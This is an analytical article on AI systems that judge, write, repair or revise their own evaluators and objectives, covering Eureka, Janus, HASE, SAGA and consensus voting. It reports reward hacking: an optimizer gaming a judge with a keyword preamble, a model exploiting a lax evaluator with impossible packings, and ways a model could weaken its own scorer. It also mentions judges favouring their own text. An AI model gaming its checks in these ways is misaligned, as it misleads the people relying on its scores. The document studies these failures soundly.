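A judge may respond to style as much as to substance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimizer that rewrote a prompt to get higher marks from a judge. The judge was supposed to check the reasons given for each answer, but it put a lot of weight on certain keywords. The optimizer made every answer begin with a fixed preamble full of those words. No rule forbade the preamble, and it raised the marks without adding any meaning.

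Checking a judge against people on a few cases can also give false confidence. The same paper found that a judge agreed with human labels on 12 of the 15 cases used to tune it (80%), but on only 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9%). If the full set includes the tuning cases, the judge agreed with people on only 16 of the other 39 (41%).

Another risk is favouritism. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models acting as evaluators recognize and favour their own text, a finding cited in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026). This bias should not favour either hypothesis when Gemini compares two of its own, but it matters more when the tournament includes hypotheses from other sources. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually got higher ratings than human experts' best guesses on 15 research goals, but Gemini was the judge. Favouritism cannot explain everything, though,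 because two OpenAI models also preferred Co-Scientist's output to that of OpenAI's o1 in a separate comparison of AI systems.

Novelty is especially hard to judge from the text of an idea. When Co-Scientist's reviewing agent had no web search, it gave ideas from published papers an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10. With web search, the average fell to 2.38. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also cites earlier research in which model-written paper reviews focused too much on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews did.

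Some projects also use model judges to measure their success. *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (2025) tracks progress by comparing the Elo ratings of generated hypotheses with those of real paper abstracts. *EvoSci* (2026) ranks ideas in pairs by telling a model that a top conference accepted one and rejected the other, so the model has to pick a winner even when both are poor. If similar judges guide a search and then grade its results, any bias that the search exploits will look like progress.

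### Good ideas that fail when someone tries them

Even a careful judge may be unable to tell from a description whether an idea will work. Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), using ideas for research on language models. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either an expert's idea or one from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and could adjust experimental details but not the core method. 58 expert reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects from 1 to 10. The team compared these scores with the scores experts had given the ideas alone in an earlier study.

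| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but their scores fell significantly more and ended lower on all four. The final differences were not statistically significant when each idea counted once, so the study does not establish that the human ideas were better. The quality of execution probably doesn't explain the AI ideas' larger drop, since reviewers found both groups' projects about equally faithful to the original ideas and gave their code the same average score.

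The reviewers were people, so this is not a direct test of model judges, but a model had helped to choose the AI ideas. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The tournament may have selected ideas that sounded effective, and the human experts may have been impressed by the same qualities until they saw the results. The gap may be different for current models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, but predicting an experiment's result from its description remains difficult.

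### The case for using judges anyway

Some searches could not run without a model as judge. Google Cloud's alternative to raw model ratings is a formula fitted to an expert's choices, but it needs features that code can measure, and the plausibility of a hypothesis about leukaemia is hard to capture in numbers. A scientist could read every candidate instead, but judging every match in the leukaemia project would have taken far longer than the time an expert spent, which was less than an hour on setup and about three hours on review at the end.

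The data-cleaning project illustrates this trade-off. The judge made the search practical, and a full training run then showed whether its choices had worked. If the cleaned data had produced a worse model, the team would have found out before relying on it. Co-Scientist's laboratory tests also check the judge's choices, but they can only correct its mistakes about ideas that someone chooses to test, so a good idea that the judge ranks near the bottom is likely to stay there.

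Judges also do better when the evidence they need is in the work they are judging. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for catching reward hacking in programming problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the unambiguous problems and missed no hacks that the researchers know of. A judge can recognize a cheating program by reading its code, but it would have to predict the result of an experiment to recognize a drug that works. This favours using judges to filter out visible faults, though detection is probably harder in large codebases with complicated goals, according to the same paper.

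According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Si and colleagues suggest training models to predict how ideas will turn out and feeding real results back into the search. A judge model trained on outcomes would at least learn from ideas that sounded good but failed. Like the formula fitted to an architect's choices, it would need new data once the search moved beyond its training examples.

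## Can a model write the scoring code if an outside check has the last word?

A model can write code that scores candidates instead of rating each one itself. This code usually takes little compute to run, and people can read it. But it may still measure the wrong thing, so several research teams use an outside check to decide which scorers to keep.

### Reward code for robots

The approach is older than AlphaEvolve. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. In reinforcement learning, a robot's control program improves by trial and error, and the reward function scores its performance along the way. Rewarding only the real goal often gives the program too little guidance. A robot hand that earns a point only for a completed handover may never earn one by chance, so engineers add partial rewards, for example for moving the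 fingers toward the object. They usually find these rewards by trial and error.

Eureka automates the trial and error of writing reward functions. GPT-4 receives the simulator's source code and a short description of the task, and writes 16 reward functions. Eureka trains a robot with each one, then scores the trained robot with the benchmark's own fitness function, which GPT-4 cannot change. Eureka puts the best reward function into the next prompt, with a record of how the values of its components changed during training. Each run has five rounds, and Eureka does five runs per task, for a total of 400 reward functions.

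Eureka looks for the reward function *R* that maximizes *F*(*A*(*R*)), where *A*(*R*) is the control program that results from training with *R*, and *F* is the fitness function. A reward function that gives points without progress on the task gains no advantage, because the robot trained with it will do badly on *F*.

This protection matters because plausible reward code can contain mistakes. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4's first version adds the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, so the hand gets a higher reward by keeping away. A revision corrects this and adds a penalty for spinning the object too fast, but above a speed of 0.5 the penalty shrinks as the spin gets faster. Its formula is exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), which gives 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 and only 0.007 at a speed of 1.5.

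Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. Without the record of components, scores on one group of tasks fell by 28.6% on average.

People still defined success, and Ma and colleagues warn that a fitness function may not match what people want, or may not exist. They also trained a humanoid robot to run, replacing the automatic feedback with a person's written comments. It ran a little slower than the robot trained with the best original reward, but its gait was safer and more stable, and most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it.

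### A cheap predictor for an expensive test

Eureka's simulator was fast enough to train a robot for every reward function. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with tasks where a single test can take hours or days. It reports that verifying AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices takes about 0.7 milliseconds, while getting an early result on how a charging method wears out a physical battery cell takes about four days.

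A fast predictor trained on a few real results can guide the search, but it can also mislead it. Liu and colleagues show this with green fluorescent protein, whose brightness biologists have measured for many mutated versions. They trained a predictor on versions close to the natural protein, froze it, and ran a search to maximize its predictions. As the search moved away from those versions, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

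Updating the predictor is hard when real results are scarce, because a standard statistical model has to learn everything from a few examples. A language model can supply some of the structure from what it already knows about the subject. Liu and colleagues tested this by predicting how many machines can send data to one receiver at once before the network starts losing data. Every predictor learned from the same 12 simulations. On eight unseen network settings, a formula written by a language model missed this limit by an average of 0.5 steps, compared with 2.125 for the best standard method, where a step is one position in the list of sender counts tested.

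Janus builds on this by letting the predictors evolve alongside the solutions:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and of the real test, and writes a Python program that predicts how well a candidate will do. The program can contain equations, thresholds and rules for special cases.
2. Janus calibrates the program by fitting its adjustable numbers to the real results so far. It can refit these numbers later without asking the model for new code.
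3. Janus keeps the evaluators that are best at picking out the strongest candidates in its archive of real results.
4. The language model writes new candidate solutions. The evaluators score them, and the promising ones wait in a pool.
5. At regular intervals, Janus chooses a candidate for the real test, based on its predicted quality, the uncertainty of that prediction and how much it differs from earlier candidates.
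6. Janus discards the predicted score once the real result arrives. Only a candidate that passes the real test can join the population from which the model breeds new solutions.

Step 3 judges an evaluator mainly by its top choices, since those candidates will use up real tests. Suppose five candidates have true scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. An evaluator that overrates each by 3 has an average error of 3 but still ranks the best one first. Another evaluator scores the first four correctly and gives the last one a 3. Its average error is 1.4, but it would send the candidate with a true score of 4 for testing instead of the best one.

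An evaluator can also be reliable for one type of solution and poor for another, so Janus groups similar programs into regions and tracks each evaluator's record in each region:

credit = (1 − α) × score on the archive + α × record in this region, where α = *n*/(*n* + κ)

Here *n* is the number of the evaluator's recommendations in the region that have had a real test, and κ sets how quickly those tests change its credit. If κ is 5, the credit of an evaluator with an archive score of 0.8 and a regional record of 0.2 drops to 0.5 after five tested recommendations.

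A bad evaluator can therefore waste real tests or rank a good candidate too low to be tested, but it can't put a fake success into the population. Janus reduces the second risk by periodically sending a new candidate to the real test without ranking it.

### What Janus saved

Liu and colleagues compared Janus with the same kind of search without evolving evaluators. They counted how many real evaluations each method needed to reach 99% of that baseline's final improvement.

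| Task | What the "real" evaluation does | Janus | Baseline | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast charging of a battery | Simulates 30 cycles at each of three temperatures | 32 | 82 | 61% |
| Managing a network queue | Runs six packet-level simulations of 8 seconds each | 100 | 222 | 55% |
| Sending two colours of light to different outputs | Simulates both wavelengths on a fine grid | 40 | 48 | 17% |
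| Controlling a chemical reactor | Solves the reactor's equations in three scenarios | 3 | 15 | 80% |
| Restocking perishable goods | Simulates 36 periods of 180 days | 5 | 29 | 83% |

The average saving per task is 59.1%, but the two largest savings come from tasks where the baseline already needed fewer than 30 evaluations. Across all five tasks, Janus needed 180 evaluations and the baseline needed 396, a saving of 55%. Each method had three runs per task, so the individual figures are rough, but Janus reached the target sooner on every task and also finished higher.

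Liu and colleagues also tried a model judge that read up to 50 earlier programs with their results and then rated each new candidate directly. Its average improvement over the budget was lower than Janus's on all five tasks, and it used about eight times as many tokens per real evaluation. For these engineering problems, at least, having a model write a scorer worked better than having it rate each candidate itself.

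Revising the evaluators helped too. On three tasks, Liu and colleagues fitted the initial evaluator and the leading evolved one to the same results, then used them to rank 40 later candidates. On a scale where 1 means a perfect top three, the evolved evaluators scored 0.970, 0.694 and 0.923, compared with 0.688, 0.000 and 0.612 for the initial ones. The battery evaluator had gained separate terms for peak temperature and several kinds of wear, which also matter in the full simulation. When Janus ran without evaluator evolution, the final improvement on the light-routing task was 430% instead of 656%.

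Janus needed fewer real evaluations than the baseline but used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many tokens for each one. On the battery task, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and Janus reached the target with about 640,000 tokens, compared with 600,000 for the baseline. On the light-routing task, Janus needed almost four times as many tokens in total. The extra tokens are worthwhile if each real evaluation takes days, but not if it takes seconds.

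The quality of the model also matters. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, Janus finished the battery search ahead of the baseline but was behind it on average over the search.

### A model that repairs its own scorer

Janus uses separate programs for prediction and for the real test, and the model never edits the real test. HASE, the system in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), gives a model more freedom. Its single small model, Qwen3-8B, can either submit a solution or edit parts of the software around it, including the evaluator that scores its work. HASE also updates the model's weights with reinforcement learning during the run, whereas FunSearch kept its model's weights frozen.

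HASE has two evaluators. The model may edit the local evaluator, which scores every solution during training. It cannot edit the outside evaluator, such as a competition leaderboard, which HASE consults only at the end of each training phase, on selected submissions. If the two disagree about a submission, HASE adds it to a "mismatch set" of test cases for future repairs.

Luo and colleagues tested this on the circle-packing problem, where the goal is to fit circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. They began with a local evaluator that checked whether the numbers and radii were valid, but not whether the circles overlapped or extended outside the square.

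| Stage | What the local evaluator checks | Local score | Outside score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Valid numbers and radii | 35.459643 | 0 |
| After the first repair | Also the square's boundary, and overlaps larger than 10⁻⁸ | 2.607072 | 2.607072 |
| A later candidate | The same | Above 0 | 0 |
| After the second repair | Overlaps larger than 10⁻¹² | 2.635983 | 2.635983 |

The first exploit produced a total radius of 35.46 for 26 circles, an average of 1.36, even though the largest circle that fits in the square has a radius of 0.5. The model repaired the evaluator by adding tests that each circle lies inside the square and that no two circles overlap.

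Two circles overlap if their centres are closer together than the sum of their radii. Computers round numbers slightly, so a checker normally allows a tiny error:

reject if distance < *r*₁ + *r*₂ − tolerance

The model's first repair set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸, while the task allowed only 10⁻¹². The looser tolerance could barely raise the score. Even if all 26 radii grew by half the tolerance, their sum would rise by only 0.00000013. But a search that enlarges circles until a constraint stops them tends to use up whatever tolerance it has, and the outside evaluator gave the resulting packing a score of zero. The model then tightened the tolerance to 10⁻¹², the two scores agreed again, and the search went on to reach 2.635983, which Luo and colleagues describe as matching the state of the art set by AlphaEvolve.

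In earlier cases, such as the one in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, people found the missing check and patched the scorer. Here the model wrote the patches, and the outside evaluator's results showed that they were needed.

HASE also repaired a checker for the Heilbronn problem, which asks for 11 points in a triangle, placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Luo and colleagues deliberately left out the test for whether the points were inside the outer triangle. The model placed points far outside it and got a local score of 0.027, but the outside check gave it zero. After it added the missing test and continued training, it reached a valid score of 0.036. A cut-off for implausibly high scores would have caught the circle-packing exploit but missed this one, because the fake score was lower than the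 later valid one.

### Why only agreement earns a reward

A model that can edit its own scorer can easily raise its score by making the scorer more lenient. It could delete the overlap test, or have the function return a billion for any input. HASE prevents such edits from being rewarded by applying a separate rule to evaluator edits. If the local and outside evaluators agree, an edit to the local one gets no reward. If they disagree, the reward is proportional to the increase in agreement on the mismatch set.

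Suppose the mismatch set contains four packings that the outside evaluator scored as zero, and the current local evaluator rejects only one of them. An edit that makes the local evaluator reject three raises agreement from one in four to three in four and earns a reward. An edit that makes it return a score of a billion for every packing lowers agreement to zero.

An evaluator that rejects every packing would satisfy this rule, because it would agree on all four cases. HASE therefore makes an edit permanent only if it also preserves the right result on a set of other cases. If those cases include a valid packing, an evaluator that rejects everything would fail.

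The rule controls changes to the evaluator, but the model can still exploit an existing gap until the next outside check. During the first circle-packing phases, training rewarded the model for impossible packings. HASE later closed the gap, but the training had already changed the model's weights. That change may have effects beyond circle packing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models trained on minor reward hacks later hacked rewards in new environments. Luo and colleagues did not report testing for such effects.

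They did show that continued training helped once the evaluator was sound. On the Heilbronn problem, a version with a repaired evaluator but frozen weights stopped at 0.022, well short of 0.036.

HASE also limited what the model could edit. In a separate task, the model wrote formulas for predicting share returns, and it could change its prompt and how the system displayed earlier formulas. It could not change the financial simulation that scored the formulas, because Luo and colleagues consider such evaluators too complex or risky to repair automatically.

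### Evaluators and solutions that improve together

In co-evolution, solutions and the tests they face change in response to each other. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work by Hillis in 1990 and applies it to a capture-the-flag game between two teams of three simulated boats, in which a language model wrote the strategies.

The evaluator scores a strategy by the weighted average of its results against a pool of opponents. Each new champion joins the pool, so later strategies have to face it too. If progress stalls, the system doubles the weight of the opponent that is hardest for the champion to beat. With five opponents at 0.2 each, the hardest one rises to 0.4 and the others fall to 0.15.

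Without co-evolution, a search can learn to beat a few familiar opponents and little else. ShinkaEvolve, a rival system using the same language model, won 78% of games against opponents from training but only 34% against new ones. The co-evolving system won 74% against training opponents and 62% against new ones. It also played extra games to evaluate its strategies, so the two systems didn't use equal amounts of computing. The resulting strategy later came first in the hardware round-robin of an international competition and third in the simulation event.

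A changing evaluator also has to be accurate. Li and colleagues found that scores from three games per opponent barely correlated with scores from 20 to 40 games (rank correlation 0.11). Removing the longer evaluations reduced the final score from 0.521 to 0.385, while keeping the pool of opponents fixed reduced it to 0.450. Each change was tested in only one run, so this is weak evidence that the longer evaluations contributed at least as much as new opponents.

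The game's rules are fixed, so changes to the pool don't alter what counts as a win. Wang and colleagues warn that if nothing outside the loop stays fixed, the evaluator and the model can adapt to each other until they settle on shared shortcuts. They cite research in which a model's own reward signals often failed to produce a reliable internal evaluator, and human preference data remained necessary.

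According to *VeriEvolve* (2026), recent systems that improve their evaluators still validate them against a benchmark, a formal verifier, known answers or human judgement. VeriEvolve has a model write checks for agents that use software tools. The model writes these checks without seeing the benchmark's verifier, which the system then uses to decide which checks to accept.

### Agreement on the cases seen so far

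An evaluator that agrees with the outside check on the candidates tested so far may still misjudge later ones. In the circle-packing run, the two agreed after the first repair even though the evaluator's tolerance was ten thousand times too large, and nobody noticed the error until a candidate relied on the excess tolerance.

The final evaluator may have gaps too. The function that Luo and colleagues print tests the boundary, the radii and the overlaps, but not the number of circles. A six-by-six grid of circles, each with a radius of 1/12, would pass those tests with a total of 36/12 = 3, which beats 2.636 but breaks the rule on the number of circles. Another part of the software may well check the count. If it doesn't, the gap would become apparent in HASE only when such a packing reached the outside evaluator.

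Checking more submissions helps, within limits. If both evaluators give the same verdict on each of 100 randomly chosen submissions, they probably disagree on less than 3% of submissions overall, since a 3% rate would produce at least one disagreement in 100 about 95% of the time. But this estimate applies only to submissions like the ones checked. A search moves toward whatever scores highest, so a rare type of error can become common within a few rounds if it raises scores. The outside check is therefore most useful on new high scorers, where Janus and HASE both apply it.

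### When the outside check is slow, partial or wrong

Luo and colleagues describe the outside score as guaranteed to be accurate. This is reasonable for circle packing, where a short program can test the rules exactly. But such a program is also fast, so a real project could run it on every candidate and would not need a separate local evaluator. The experiment demonstrates the repair method on a problem where people already know how to check whether a solution is valid.

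The method would be more useful where outside checks take a lot of time or money, but those checks are often imperfect. All five "real" evaluations in the Janus study are computer models. For the battery task, the simulator runs a simplified model of a cell for 30 cycles, and a statistical formula then estimates the battery's lifetime. Janus cannot edit this procedure, so it works as an outside check on the evaluators that need less computation, but it is still a proxy for a physical battery. An error in the simulator would affect every battery result that Janus accepts.

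A fixed check can also be too narrow. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table. Each digit in a pair is 1 or 2, so there are four possible pairs. The verifier checks only the last pair, so it accepts 4⁵ = 1,024 answers of the right length, only one of which is correct.

A rule that rewards agreement would make this problem worse. Suppose HASE used this verifier as its outside check and started with a local evaluator that tested all six pairs. The local evaluator would reject answers that the verifier accepts, and HASE would treat each disagreement as a fault in the local evaluator. The model could then earn a reward by deleting the five extra tests.

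Errors in the other direction can be harder to notice. *Scaling Science* (2026) points out that if a simulation wrongly gives a good candidate a low score and the system records a failure, the language model may see that result repeatedly in later prompts. A physical test could correct the error, but testing takes far longer than generating proposals, so most rejected candidates will never be tested. The paper recommends recording which version of the evaluator produced each result, so that researchers can revisit old results when the evaluator turns out to be wrong.

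Some systems don't use the outside check during the search. In *MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, Aregbede et al., 2026), a language model writes evaluators for programs that control robots, including one that solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a robot arm. Every evaluator scores the same recorded attempts by an initial program, and a majority vote among several model judgements picks the best evaluator. The judges can see how often the initial program succeeded, but this figure is the same for every evaluator, so it is little help in choosing between them. After a few rounds, the system freezes the winning evaluator and uses it to search for better control programs.

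The simulator records whether each program completes the task, but the search never uses that information. The method still beat a version of Eureka adapted to the same tasks, and the best puzzle-solving program also ran on a physical robot. Searches with unrevised evaluators solved neither type of task. If the frozen evaluator had favoured the wrong behaviour, the recorded success rate could have revealed the problem but would not have steered the search away from it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) makes a related point about Eureka and its successors, that a reward used in training is not an independent verifier.

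## What happens when the system revises its own objectives?

Eureka, Janus and HASE let a model write or repair scoring code, but the goal stayed the same throughout each run. In the next step of the handover, the outer loop changes the goal itself by adding, dropping or reweighting aims.

The outer loop in *EvoX* (2026) revises the search strategy rather than the objective. The strategy determines which earlier programs to show the model and what kind of change to ask for. A task-specific evaluator still supplies the scores, so a better strategy can find higher-scoring programs but can't change how they are scored.

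### Why the first objective is often wrong

Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, argue that scientists seldom know the right objectives before a search begins. Scientists start with a few measurable proxies, look at what the search produces, and add a requirement when they notice something wrong with the results. They have to do this because optimizers exploit whatever the proxies leave out.

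One example is a plant that separates butanol from water. When the only objective was the purity of the products, a reinforcement learning agent designed plants that separated the mixture fully but included equipment that did nothing for the separation, because the objective didn't penalize extra equipment. An engineer would notice this and add a term for cost, then have to decide how much cost should count against purity.

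With ten possible objectives, there are 1,024 ways to choose which ones to include, even before anyone sets their weights. AlphaEvolve users make these decisions by hand, and one complained in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes". Du and colleagues want to automate the process.

### SAGA's two loops

Their system is called SAGA, for Scientific Autonomous Goal-evolving Agent. A user describes the goal in ordinary language and can add background notes, starting objectives and starting candidates. SAGA then repeats four steps:

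1. The planner compares the goal with the latest progress report and proposes objectives, each with a description, a direction (maximize or minimize) and an optional weight. An objective can score single candidates, score the whole population (for diversity, say) or act as a pass-or-fail filter.
2. The implementer looks for an existing scoring function that fits each objective. If it finds none, it searches the web for suitable methods, writes the code and tests it in an isolated container. If it can't find a reliable way to compute the objective, it sends the plan back for revision.
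3. The optimizer runs the inner loop under the current objectives.
4. The analyzer tracks the scores, writes code to examine individual candidates and reports what looks wrong. It can also end the run.

The planner runs on OpenAI's GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the new scoring functions. After the last round, a separate selector can choose among the candidates from every round, so a good early design is still available after the objectives change.

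SAGA has three levels of human involvement. In co-pilot mode, scientists can revise both the planner's objectives and the analyzer's report. In semi-pilot mode, they comment only on the report, and the planner turns their comments into objectives. In autopilot mode, the system makes all these decisions alone.

### An antibiotic run on autopilot

Du and colleagues publish an abridged log of an autopilot run that designed antibiotic molecules. The log's introduction mentions a scientist asking for higher activity, but that request appears only in the semi-pilot log, so they probably swapped the two descriptions.

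The search started with five objectives: high predicted activity against bacteria, low predicted toxicity, novelty, the absence of structures typical of known antibiotics, and similarity to molecules that suppliers sell. In the first round, average predicted activity rose from 0.0008 to 0.1051 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The analyzer then listed the drawbacks that came with this gain. A standard drug-likeness score, which reflects properties such as size and flexibility, had fallen by 0.054 to 0.725, and the safety score by 0.071 to 0.751. More active molecules tended to be less drug-like, with a correlation of −0.37. Among the highly active molecules, 80% contained primary amines and 40% contained morpholine rings. The body tends to break down both groups quickly, so such a drug might not last long enough to work.

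In response, the planner proposed a score for metabolic stability:

stability = 1 − 0.15 × primary amines − 0.12 × morpholine rings − 0.18 × phenols − 0.10 × aldehydes and ketones

Each name stands for the number of such groups in the molecule, and the score can't fall below zero. A molecule with one primary amine and one morpholine ring scores 0.73. In this task, SAGA multiplies all the scores, so this molecule needs 37% more predicted activity to match an otherwise equal molecule without the two groups.

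The second new score multiplies the standard drug-likeness score by penalties for complexity. Each rotatable bond beyond six multiplies the score by 0.9, and milder penalties apply to molecules that weigh more than 400 or have too few saturated carbon atoms. A molecule with a standard score of 0.7, eight rotatable bonds, a molecular weight of 450 and 35% saturated carbons gets a new score of 0.7 × 0.81 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.46.

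Because these formulas are easy to read, their flaws are easy to find. A molecule whose weak point isn't one of the four listed groups gets the full stability score. The pattern for aldehydes and ketones also matches many amides, including paracetamol, which would lose 0.10 for a ketone it doesn't have. This error is small, and Du and colleagues report that experts later confirmed that the stability score was correct. But on autopilot, new scoring code starts guiding the search before any expert has looked at it.

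### SAGA against fixed objectives

To test whether the outer loop helps, Du and colleagues switched it off and ran the same optimizer with only the starting objectives. They compared the top 100 molecules on 11 computed measures, using pass marks that chemists had chosen. The fixed search increased predicted activity at the expense of drug-likeness, while SAGA's molecules passed the full set of tests more often. Similarly, for permanent magnets, the fixed search maximized magnetization and minimized supply risk but produced materials that were not reasonably stable.

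This comparison favours SAGA because the fixed search's starting scores left out two requirements that were already written down: drug-likeness, in the goal, and avoiding problematic structures, in the background notes. A chemist writing a fixed scorer from the same text would probably have included drug-likeness from the start. The result shows that turning the whole written goal into scores is useful, but not that SAGA finds requirements a person would have missed. Metabolic stability is a better candidate for such a requirement, since the goal and notes don't mention it.

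Du and colleagues also gave autopilot's final objectives to REINVENT4, an established molecule generator, whose results also improved. So the objectives have some value apart from SAGA's optimizer. But in a supplementary analysis, objectives proposed after the first iteration did not obviously raise the pass rates. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the main text that the two new scores led to better molecules.

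Four of the 11 measures, including predicted activity, are also among the starting objectives, so an error in the activity model would inflate both the search score and the final result.

### Laboratory results

The laboratory tests avoid that problem. Du and colleagues had 28 compounds made and tested them on the bacterium *E. coli*. Four stopped more than 80% of growth at 128 micrograms per millilitre when combined with a substance that makes the bacterium's outer membrane easier to cross. Three were toxic to human cells at their effective dose. The fourth, compound 8, showed minimal toxicity and has little structural similarity to any known antibiotic.

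Compound 8 is only a starting point for a drug. It needed the full 128 micrograms even with the membrane weakened, whereas many antibiotics in use work at a few micrograms or less without that help. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it needs to be more potent and better at entering cells.

In a second project, SAGA designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to bind PD-L1, a protein that tumours use to suppress immune attack. Three of the 24 tested designs bound PD-L1, with dissociation constants of 300, 390 and 395 nanomolar (the concentration at which half of the target is occupied, so lower means tighter binding). SAGA's combined score separated binders from non-binders (*p* = 0.03), while no single measure did so at the usual 0.05 threshold. Because there were only three binders and several measures were tested, this is weak evidence that the combined score is better.

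Neither experiment included designs from a fixed-objective search. If four of 28 compounds from such a search had also been active, the outer loop would have added nothing at this stage. As with Co-Scientist's tournament, the laboratory results don't show how much the revised objectives contributed, as distinct from the optimizer, the activity model and the chemists.

The chemists contributed a lot. One set of tested compounds came from co-pilot runs, in which scientists could edit every objective, and the other came from all three modes. For both sets, the team searched for purchasable molecules similar to SAGA's designs, checked them against the same computed measures, and had experts choose which to test. The laboratory therefore tested close analogs of SAGA's designs rather than the designs themselves, and none of the results shows what autopilot can do on its own.

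Du and colleagues don't state which mode produced the tested nanobodies. The best binder has a helix in a loop that is usually unstructured, which may be a clue. In co-pilot mode, a scientist demanded such a helix. In semi-pilot mode, a scientist asked for a more reliable structure in that loop, and the planner then added a rule requiring a helix of at least nine amino acids there. The autopilot log contains no helix objective. This suggests a person influenced the best binder's design, though a helix could also have emerged without a rule.

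### What people still decided

Even when SAGA ran on autopilot, people wrote the goal and background notes, chose the type of thing to design, supplied the optimizer and limited the number of rounds. They sometimes protected particular objectives too. In the nanobody notes, they listed eight that the planner must always include, although it can change their weights, and in the notes for the separation plant, they required purity to remain the focus. These limits are relevant to whether SAGA still counts as narrow, but they give the planner far more freedom than an AlphaEvolve user gives the proposer.

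The planner can use that room to rebalance a search substantially. In the autopilot nanobody run, it cut the weight on overall structural confidence from 3 to 1 and doubled the weight on salt bridges, which are attractions between opposite charges. In the next round, salt bridges increased and the designs had fewer features likely to cause manufacturing problems. But hydrogen bonds and the area of contact with the target decreased, and the planner then raised the weights on both. Each revision improved some properties and worsened others, as often happens when people tune weights by hand.

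### Letting objectives vote

SAGA relies on one planner to choose what to optimize next. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) instead proposes consensus objective aggregation, which keeps many objectives at once and combines their rankings.

One test used 3-SAT, a classic problem in computer science. The task is to set true-or-false variables so that every condition in a long list holds. Each condition names three variables, gives a value for each, and holds if at least one of them has its given value. A model rewrote the equations of a physics-inspired solver. Choosing an objective is difficult here because a solver that is fast with 100 variables may fail with 1,000, and testing every solver at large sizes would take too much compute.

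A person wrote the first objective, which fits curves to a solver's results at small sizes and predicts its cost at 2,000 variables. One agent then writes more objectives as Python functions, each of which ranks every solver found so far. A "meta-agent" periodically reviews the objectives and can raise or lower their influence. All the agents run on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

The voting rule starts by measuring how far two objectives agree. For every pair of solvers, they either put the same one first or they don't. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree, so it runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. Each objective *i* then gets a weight:

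*w*ᵢ ∝ max(median τ of *i* with the other objectives, 0) × 0.9^age

The age is the number of rounds since the system created the objective, so after ten rounds an objective keeps 35% of its original influence. The system scales the weights to add up to 1 and gives each solver *j* a consensus score:

*C*ⱼ = sum over all objectives of *w*ᵢ × *R*ᵢⱼ / (*n* − 1)

Here *R*ᵢⱼ is the solver's rank under objective *i*, counting from 0 for the best, and *n* is the number of solvers. Lower is better. Because the vote uses ranks, an objective can't dominate it by returning huge numbers. The score of a billion that broke other evaluators would count only as one first or last place.

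### When the majority is wrong

Suppose there are five solvers and four objectives of the same age. Objectives 1, 2 and 3 rank the solvers identically, and objective 4 ranks them in the reverse order.

| Solver | Rank under objectives 1, 2 and 3 | Rank under objective 4 | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| E | 4 | 0 | 1 |

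Objectives 1, 2 and 3 have a τ of 1 with each other and −1 with objective 4, so each has a median of 1. Objective 4 has a median of −1, so its weight is zero. The first three each get a third of the vote, and solver A wins. This is the correct result if objective 4 contains a bug.

Now suppose that objectives 1 to 3 all extrapolate from small problems, that A's performance collapses on large ones, and that only objective 4 measures performance on large problems directly. The calculation is unchanged, so objective 4, the correct one, does not affect the ranking, and E, the best solver, comes last.

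The meta-agent can't repair this by changing weights, because it multiplies them and the correct objective's weight is zero. If it also sets the three wrong objectives to zero, the published rule then weights all four equally. Three of the four are wrong, so A still wins. The system would have to write three more correct objectives before E moved ahead.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can't distinguish a well-informed majority from an echo chamber. In their portfolio of 42 objectives, a group of 23 linked by high correlations held 74% of the weight. The meta-agent's multipliers raised this to 90%, though they also shifted influence toward results on large problems, which fits the research goal. Because one model wrote nearly all the objectives, they may also share its mistakes.

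The vote did correct an error. The human-written objective ranked one solver second out of 414, although nobody had tested it beyond 320 variables. Its results at small sizes happened to fit a favourable curve almost perfectly. A solver that had handled 1,810 variables ranked only sixth. The vote moved the less-tested solver down to 172nd, because many of the newer objectives gave credit for demonstrated performance.

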